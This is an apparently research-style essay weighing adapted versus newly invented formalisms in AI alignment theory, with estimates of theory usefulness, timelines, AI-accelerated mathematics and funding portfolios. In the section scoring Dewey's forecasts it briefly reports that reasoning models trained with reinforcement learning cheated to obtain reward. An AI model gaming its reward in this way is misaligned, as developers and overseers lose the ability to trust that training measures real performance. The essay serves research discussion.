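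We can correct for the head start by comparing the formalisms at the same age, but this doesn't make logical induction look much better. Researchers had an algorithm for solving influence diagrams directly within two years, and by 2008 they had used inverse reinforcement learning to work out taxi drivers' route preferences from GPS records. Ten years after they were introduced, both formalisms were further along than logical induction is now.

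But that comparison is biased too. Alignment researchers chose these formalisms partly because they already worked, and nobody in 2016 considered borrowing one from 1984 that had produced nothing useful. Logical induction is still going through that selection. The borrowed formalisms also came from fields with practical aims, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues were not trying to write a usable algorithm.

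Whether the head start is a bias depends on the decision. A researcher choosing a formalism for next year's project should count it as an advantage of borrowing, since the project will benefit from it. A funder deciding whether the field should develop any new formalisms should discount it, because every borrowed formalism was once new and had no solvers either.

### What ten years without use can show

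Suppose 100 new theories each have a 20% chance of being useful, and useful theories take a median of 20 years to find a use. About 20 of the 100 will eventually find a use, but only about 6 will have done so after ten years. At that point, the other 14 look just like the 80 that never will. A theory that has gone a decade without practical use therefore still has about a 15% chance of being useful, down from 20% at the start.

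With a median of five years, 15 of the 20 find a use within the decade. Only 5 of the remaining 85 theories are useful, which is about 6%. In general, if the initial chance is *p*, the median wait is *m* years and *t* years have passed without use, the chance becomes

*p* · 2<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup> / (*p* · 2<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup> + 1 − *p*).

If the true median is 20 years, ten years is too soon to conclude much. It would take about 45 years without use to bring the chance down from 20% to 5%. With a median of five years, it would take about 11.

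Someone unsure about the lag can average over both cases. If the two medians are equally likely, the chance falls from 20% to about 11%.

The formula assumes a constant rate, meaning that a useful theory which hasn't yet found a use has the same chance of finding one every year. With a median of 20 years, that is about 3.4% a year. This could be wrong in either direction:

- Theories may need a period of development before anyone can use them. Suppose no use is possible for the first eight years, and half the useful theories then find one within the next 12. The median is still 20 years, but after ten years without use the chance is 18%, because only two of those years were a real test.
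- The rate may fall over time. If 40% of useful theories find a use in the first decade instead of 29%, and the median is still 20 years, the chance drops to 13%.

Some evidence supports a falling rate. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls his earlier finding that papers almost nobody cites become much less likely to be rediscovered the longer they go unnoticed. But he also found that the length of the wait matters less for papers with a moderate number of citations. Logical induction is closer to this second group, since philosophers, game theorists and a large funder all noticed it. A constant rate may therefore be a fair approximation for it, though van Raan counted citations, not practical uses.

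The same calculation applies to causal incentive analysis, which started in 2019. There is no public evidence that a developer has used its graphical tests on a released system. With a 20-year median, seven years without use lowers the estimate from 20% to 16%, compared with 15% for logical induction after ten years. A difference of one percentage point is no reason to prefer either strategy. The initial 20% is also invented, and people who disagree about the programmes mostly disagree about what it should be.

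### Theories that arrive too late

Waiting longer to judge a theory makes sense only if a late result would still be useful. A theory of how to align a certain kind of AI system may not help if it comes after developers have built and released that system. MIRI had this concern in mind when it said that its agent-foundations work was unlikely to yield significant results in time.

Forecasts of how much time is left have become much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually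 all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as this implies was below 4% in even the most aggressive of the group's models. Lifland and colleagues checked the new forecast with several simpler methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They acknowledge they wrote the update quickly and can't yet explain why their model was so far off. The forecast has moved so far in three months that it could move again, in either direction, but a theorist would be unwise to plan on having 20 years.

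When there is a deadline, the chance that a theory will be used in time matters more than the chance that it is useful at all. For a theory that has gone ten years without use, the longer of the two possible lags implies a 15% chance that it is useful and, if it is, a 29% chance that it will first be used in the next ten years. With the shorter lag, these chances are 6% and 75%. The overall chance of a first use in the next ten years is therefore about 4% with either lag, and the chance in the next two years is about 1%.

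This doesn't mean that everyone with short timelines should drop such work. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that two years or 25 years remain. With a 20-year median, the theory has a 1% chance of finding a use in time in the first case and a 9% chance in the second, for an average of about 5%. Nine-tenths of that comes from the 25-year case, so the funder is mostly betting that AI progress slows down or that governments pause it. Lifland and colleagues argue for a pause, which would make slow research more valuable. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI systems finish the theory. That would help only if people could trust the result, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such systems.

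### Does AI shorten the wait?

The AI progress that brings the deadline closer could also speed up the theory. AI has certainly sped up theorem proving. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. Arguably the most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models in November 2026.

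On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and that results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs. A theorist who has stated a conjecture precisely can now reasonably hope for an answer the same day.

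Practical use has not sped up to the same extent. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the 372 results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly in signal processing. The earlier running time was proportional to *n* log *n*, and the new method raises the logarithm to a power of about 0.9999999999999. Even ignoring overheads, this would save less than a trillionth of the work on a signal with a billion points. Aaronson expected some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understood them, but almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the conjectures but found the paper that proved it "impossible to read" without help from AI.

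Scientists in other fields describe a similar shift. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent AI users, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

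Alignment theorists are better placed than biologists to test their theories, because they can run many of their tests on a computer and AI agents can write the code. Richens and colleagues, for example, used a simulated environment to test their method for recovering world models, and an AI system could help extend that test well beyond its 20 states. Studies of how people respond to an assistant still need human participants, as the Minecraft study did.

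How much AI shortens the total lag depends on which stages it speeds up. Suppose a theory takes 20 years, with five spent proving theorems and 15 spent finding the right definitions, extending them and testing them. Even if AI made the proofs instant, the theory would still take 15 years.

### Proving theorems and choosing definitions

The early history of causal incentive analysis shows why the distinction between theorems and definitions matters. An AI system given the 2019 definition of an incentive could have proved any number of correct theorems about it, and a computer could have checked them all, without anyone learning that the definition was wrong. Carey compared the definition with what people mean by an incentive and saw that it covered events the agent could not cause. Similarly, today's AI could probably find many of the proofs about logical induction quickly. The harder step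 was to think of judging beliefs by whether an efficient trader could exploit them.

Ordinary mathematics has a version of this problem. Lean, the language in which a computer checked many of OpenAI's proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement. As Leech and colleagues point out, somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. When a mathematician named Bloom built a list of the problems left by Paul Erdős, some were ambiguous, and he had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Bloom could start from Erdős's wording, while someone trying to define "agent" or "trust" has only examples and intuitions.

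Scientists' use of AI fits this picture. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose directions to explore. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. This shows how scientists choose to divide the work, but the model might be capable of more than they ask of it.

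AI could also help with definitions indirectly, by testing them. A system that finds counterexamples to conjectures may be able to find cases where a definition gives a plainly wrong answer. It could generate thousands of small influence diagrams and pick out those where the definition gives a strange result. A person would still have to decide whether the definition or the intuition is wrong, but reading a list of candidates is much faster than thinking of them.

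There is little public evidence that AI is already speeding up agent foundations, and most of it is remarks such as Demski's about working with Claude. If AI does shorten the lag between a theory and its use, each further year without use will be stronger evidence against the theory. Five more years without use would lower a theory's chance of being useful from 15% to 13% if the median wait stays at 20 years, but to 8% if AI cuts the wait to five. Programmes that adapt existing formalisms will probably speed up first, because they already have precise open problems to give to an AI. Comparing them with other programmes may therefore be even less fair over the next ten years than over the last ten.

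## Did the choice of strategy cause the difference in outcomes?

Even a fair comparison would not show that the choice of strategy caused the difference in outcomes. The groups that adapted formalisms also tended to work at famous institutions, attract more funding and write for academic reviewers. They chose problems that existing mathematics could express, and some worked on the kind of AI that companies went on to build. Any of these factors could explain why assistance games reached a working prototype and logical induction did not, even if the two strategies are equally good.

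### Institutions, money and reviewers

Separating the effect of an institution from the effect of a strategy takes examples of both strategies at both kinds of institution. The best-known programmes fill only three of the four combinations. (The table omits inner alignment, whose authors came from several places.)

| | Large laboratory or university | MIRI and its associates |
| --- | --- | --- |
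| Adapted | Causal incentive analysis, assistance games, debate and preference learning continue; impact measures and safe interruptibility gave way to other tools | Quantilizers gave way to other methods |
| Invented | No example | Factored sets and infra-Bayesianism continue; logical induction has little direct follow-up |

Support from a large institution was not enough by itself, since research on impact measures faded despite DeepMind's involvement. But nobody knows how far logical induction would have spread if a group at UC Berkeley had published it. Reputation seems to help in science generally. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026), a statistical study of research articles, finds that larger and better-known teams get more citations, regardless of the kind of novelty in their papers.

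Funding also differed. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley about ten times as much as it gave MIRI in 2016. In 2017 it gave almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI, compared with $3.75 million to MIRI. However, MIRI spent over four times as much in 2020 as in 2016, and its largest project in those better-funded years, an attempt at inventing, still failed.

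Strategy may also have caused part of the funding gap. Daniel Dewey argued in 2017 that MIRI's agenda was a poor way to draw new people into the field because few AI researchers liked it. If inventing puts off academics and funders give it less money as a result, then underfunding is one way that inventing fails. A researcher choosing a project has to take the lower funding as given, but a funder can change it.

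Dewey also considered MIRI's writing style and concluded that it explained only part of the cool reception of its work. MIRI wrote very differently from academics, and he accepted that this lost it some interest. But the outside reviewers of 2016 had mostly described the papers accurately. Dewey had talked at length with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and was fairly confident that their doubts came mostly from technical knowledge and research taste.

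Dewey reached a different conclusion about MIRI's decision theory. He thought it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the fact that few philosophers had taken it up. He did so because he knew a few philosophers who had studied it seriously and rated it highly, whereas he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who admired the rest of the agenda. After he wrote, the case for blaming style became a little stronger, because by October 2017 Open Philanthropy had found one such researcher, the reviewer who praised logical induction.

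### Harder problems and the rise of deep learning

People invent formalisms mainly for problems they can't state in existing ones, and those problems may be harder. A hospital with excellent doctors can likewise have a high death rate because it takes the sickest patients. Suppose each strategy solves 60% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. Ten programmes that adapt formalisms, eight on easy problems and two on hard ones, would solve five on average. Ten that invent formalisms, two on easy problems and eight on hard ones, would solve two. Adapting would succeed two and a half times as often, even though the strategies are equally effective on problems of the same difficulty.

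Comparing the strategies on the same problem helps correct for problem choice, and a few such comparisons are possible. On logical uncertainty, Garrabrant and colleagues' new criterion gives more guidance about the long run, while Pettigrew's adapted account gives more about a particular day. On eliciting latent knowledge, causal influence diagrams were used to give a clean impossibility proof, but the proof assumes there is no mismatch between human and machine concepts. Nobody has invented a formalism that handles the mismatch either. These comparisons don't clearly favour either strategy, which is some evidence that problem choice explains part of the overall gap in outcomes.

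Deep learning explains more of RLHF's success than of the other programmes' outcomes. RLHF needs a large network that people can correct by rating its answers, and deep learning supplied one. Deep learning suited assistance games much less well, because a trained network has no obvious place to represent uncertainty about human goals. It neither helped nor hurt influence diagrams much, but it did hurt MIRI, which had based its research on a different kind of AI.

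Around 2016 Paul Christiano argued that developers might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that alignment researchers should work on that case. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says he thinks events have vindicated the prediction but not the research strategy. Even if developers could build a system without understanding intelligence, aligning it could still require that understanding. The rise of deep learning is therefore strong evidence against MIRI's forecast about AI but only weak evidence against its view of what alignment requires.

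### What large studies of science have found

There are too few alignment programmes to separate this many explanations, but *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) studied novelty in 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, it compared how often scientists cite the two together with how often they would by chance. A paper's median pair shows how conventional the paper is overall, and its more unusual pairs show whether it contains anything novel. The table gives the share of papers from the 1990s that reached the top 5% for citations within eight years.

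| | Very conventional overall | Less conventional overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some unusual pairs | 9.11% | 5.33% |
| No unusual pairs | 5.82% | 2.05% |

Papers that added something unusual to a very familiar base did best, at nearly twice the average rate. Assistance games seem to fit this pattern, since most of the parts were standard and the new step was to make the human a player. But logical induction also rests on familiar material, including Dutch books and Brouwer's theorem, so the finding does not clearly separate the two strategies.

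Two examples suggest that an inventor can, with little effort, put a new theory in a form that readers already know how to check. Uzzi et al. point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although he had used his new calculus to find them. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds.

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that nobody had cited together before. Of about a million articles published in 2001, 11% did. The most novel papers had 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% of their field for citations over 14 years, so if an ordinary paper's chance is 1%, theirs is about 1.4%. Their citation counts were also 15% more spread out, which means the most novel papers carried more risk as well as a better chance of a big success.

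The same papers did worse on other measures. They appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of comparable papers, and they were less likely to be among the most cited in their first three years. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. The novel papers also tended to become big hits in other fields rather than their own. If logical induction were a good invented theory, we would expect roughly this pattern: poor results at mainstream venues, slow recognition, and more interest from philosophers than from machine learning researchers. We would expect the same of a weak theory that happened to interest a few philosophers.

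Newer studies are less encouraging for inventors. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* found that papers new only in their results had about 43% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations than papers new in theory, method and results together. That favours borrowing a theory and using it to find something new. However, the study counted citations over five years, which Wang and colleagues found is too short a period to judge many novel papers.

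In economics, a paper's subject matters more for citations than its distance from earlier work. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) finds that papers in fast-moving areas were about 1.6 times as likely to be highly cited as papers in settled ones. Being far from existing work added only 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points to that likelihood. If alignment is similar, the growth of deep learning could explain much of the difference in attention between research programmes.

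Hill, Yin and colleagues found a "pivot penalty", in which scientists' new papers have less impact the further they move from their earlier work. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that the study covered more than 25 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. Adapting often lets people stay close to what they know. Russell, for example, had helped to develop inverse reinforcement learning long before the Berkeley group adapted it. Some of adapting's success may therefore come from experience with the formalism, an advantage that someone who had to learn it first would not have.

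These studies all measure citations, and none identifies papers that introduce a new formalism. They support the rival explanations, especially reputation, growth of the subject and experience, better than they support either strategy.

### Scoring Dewey's forecasts

Forecasts from before the results were known are harder to bend to fit them. Dewey gave three in 2017:

- about 20% that MIRI's agenda, if it reached a high level of maturity while others did little alignment research, would significantly help people build aligned AI
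- about 10% once he allowed for the other research that people would in fact do
- 75%, with a question mark, that other research looked more promising, especially training systems to reason as people do or as people approve.

Nobody can score the first two forecasts, because both are about what would follow if the agenda matured, and it never has. Its failure to mature isn't evidence for or against either one.

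One of Dewey's reasons has held up fairly well for nine years. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped engineers fix or design a real AI system, and he said that attempts to do this would be most likely to raise his confidence. In the nearest attempt since then, Dragonevskiy trained language models against simulated traders. This made small models more consistent, but it didn't use a logical inductor.

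We can partly score the 75% forecast. As he expected, learning from human examples and ratings became the standard way to make AI systems useful, and they now usually follow instructions. But he had in mind a more demanding approach, in which people would approve each step in a system's reasoning, and he hoped a very harmful decision would then have to pass through many approved steps. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, and some of these have cheated to get their reward. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* cites OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

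People still disagree about whether the approach will work for much more capable systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

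Even if the 75% forecast counts as correct, one success is only modest evidence that Dewey's judgement was better than that of someone who had said 50%. That person would have given the actual outcome two-thirds of the probability that Dewey did. The comparison is also uneven, since hundreds of people worked on learning from human feedback and very few on MIRI's agenda, partly because funders shared Dewey's doubts.

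### The case for and against agent foundations

Ngo disagrees with Dewey's whole approach. He argues that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that still consistently aims at deep scientific progress. He thinks such progress matters because alignment researchers want to influence an unprecedented transition. Scientific theories such as Newton's are the only ideas known to hold up so far from the conditions in which they were first tested, so an engineering improvement to a current model may not carry over.

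*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo 2026) extends this to the choice of concepts. Machine learning researchers used to think of goals as reward functions that a designer sets, so the idea of giving an AI an instruction in plain English barely made sense to them until language models made it ordinary. Ngo thinks alignment researchers wasted years translating their ideas into machine learning terms. One of his examples is "goal misgeneralization", which describes a system that learns the wrong goal as having generalised incorrectly, when the difficulty is that nobody has defined correct generalisation.

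Ngo is less sure about Owain Evans's work on "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model uses facts from its training that don't appear in its prompt. Putting that idea in machine learning terms seems to have helped Evans and others run interesting experiments. Ngo also grants that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise, but he still advises building new concepts until they can replace the old ones.

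*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* replies that new concepts rarely replace old ones until an experiment distinguishes between them. It cites the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for the Earth's motion through the aether and gave evidence for Einstein's physics over Newton's. This fits Ngo's own account, since theorists' arguments about instructions changed few minds until working language models existed.

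Several readers replied that little has come of agent foundations. One had contributed to an early result on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. He called the field "extremely fun" mathematics and philosophy, but said it had little to do with aligning the AI that companies are building now. His criticism is damaging because he had good reason to think well of the work.

Another reader listed more promising research, including multi-agent game theory and the study of agents with causal graphs. Ngo answered that he liked these too and counted both as agent foundations. This makes his claim easier to defend but also changes it. The study of agents with causal graphs is an adapted programme, so if it belongs to agent foundations, Ngo is defending ambitious theory in general against engineering, and someone who adapts a formalism can agree with him.

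A different objection is that intelligence may be too messy for a theory as simple as those of physics. Ngo replies that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands looks just like one that is truly messy. He admits that some fields have stayed messy, and in an earlier debate he took the other side. A reader had imagined two groups of early astronomers, one insisting that planets move in perfect circles and the other that no simple rule exists, and argued that the first group was wrong but its successors found the right answer. Ngo agreed about planets, but suggested that sociologists who worked the same way might spend years on elegant equations built on unjustified simplifications.

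Nobody has shown whether a simple theory can describe intelligence. The success of simple theories such as Newton's can't settle the question, because people forget the elegant theories that described nothing.

The sharpest critics say that toy models make research look more rigorous than it is. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from a model, but readers may think it shows something about the world. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, wrote that he found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his research. A critic replied that theorists can now test their ideas on cheap, somewhat agent-like AI systems. If a theory of agency doesn't explain anything about those systems, or about people, why trust it about the first dangerous ones?

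Another reader defended Altair by listing ideas that began with thought experiments or mathematics, including relativity, information theory and Turing machines, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that scientists kept the successful theories because they later survived tests. This seems right, but it supports testing theories eventually, not at the start. The charge also applies to adapted formalisms. Everitt and colleagues' tests had full proofs, but the click-predictor example still showed that an unsafe system could pass a correct test.

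Defenders of mathematical safety work have a more practical case. The work costs little because it needs few computers, and many of the people suited to it would not be especially good at experiments with neural networks. Even if current methods are enough for the first human-level systems, they may fail on far more capable ones, and theory started now could be ready for those. Soares gave Dewey an example of why early foundations matter. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that small decision still causes security flaws. The case is strongest if there is enough time to develop the theory, and it supports adapted theory as much as invented theory.

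### How far the outcomes should change one's mind

Suppose someone in 2016 thought adapting and inventing were equally likely to be the better strategy for alignment. They now see that two adapted programmes are still growing and one invented programme has no practical use. Suppose also that each of these three outcomes had a 60% chance if adapting is better and a 40% chance if inventing is. Each outcome then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40 = 1.5, meaning it is 1.5 times as probable if adapting is better.

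If the three outcomes are independent, the ratios multiply:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, and 3.375 / (3.375 + 1) ≈ 77%.

If one common cause explains all three outcomes, they count as a single piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a person who started at 50% moves to 1.5/2.5 = 60%. If the measure of success would have favoured adapted programmes whichever strategy was better, each outcome was equally likely either way, so the ratio is 1 and the person stays at 50%.

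The 77% figure is hard to defend because the outcomes share several causes. Both adapted programmes had strong institutions and familiar mathematics behind them, while logical induction lacked strong institutions and relied less on familiar mathematics. Someone who finds all three readings equally plausible after seeing the results would average them and reach about 62%. The starting point matters at least as much. A person who began at 30% would reach 59%, 39% or 30% under the three readings, and would favour adapting only if they treated the cases as independent.

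### What a researcher and a funder should do

Even 77% makes less difference to a researcher than it seems to. Suppose a project has a 12% chance of success with the better strategy and an 8% chance with the other.

| Confidence that adapting is better | Chance of success if adapting | Chance of success if inventing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 77% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |

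If training or taste makes someone 30% more likely to succeed at inventing than in these figures, they should invent in all three cases. The pivot penalty suggests that people could easily differ by that much. A specialist in causal inference probably has good reason to adapt, but a logician might have to move further from their field to adapt than to invent.

A funder can back both strategies, and should worry about projects failing together. Suppose the funder can afford ten projects and needs just one to succeed. In an extreme case, only one of the strategies can work, and each project that uses it has a 20% chance of success.

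| Confidence in adapting | Best split (adapted, invented) | Chance of a success | Chance if all ten adapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 77% | 8, 2 | 72% | 69% |
| 60% | 6, 4 | 68% | 54% |
| 50% | 5, 5 | 67% | 45% |

The best portfolio includes some inventing in every case, and the loss from leaving it out is already large at 60%. Evidence from science in general also supports including some. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports an earlier finding that novel combinations get fewer citations on average, but that their citation counts vary more. A funder who needs one big success can accept the lower average.

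These splits describe the whole field, and most funders pay for only part of it. Suppose other people support eight adapted projects and no invented ones. At 77% confidence, a ninth adapted project would raise the chance of a success by 2.6 percentage points, and the first invented project would raise it by 4.6 points. Dewey made a similar argument in 2017, without the arithmetic. He was excited to support at least some of MIRI's agenda, even though he gave it only a 10% chance of being useful, because few other funders or AI researchers were likely to take it up.
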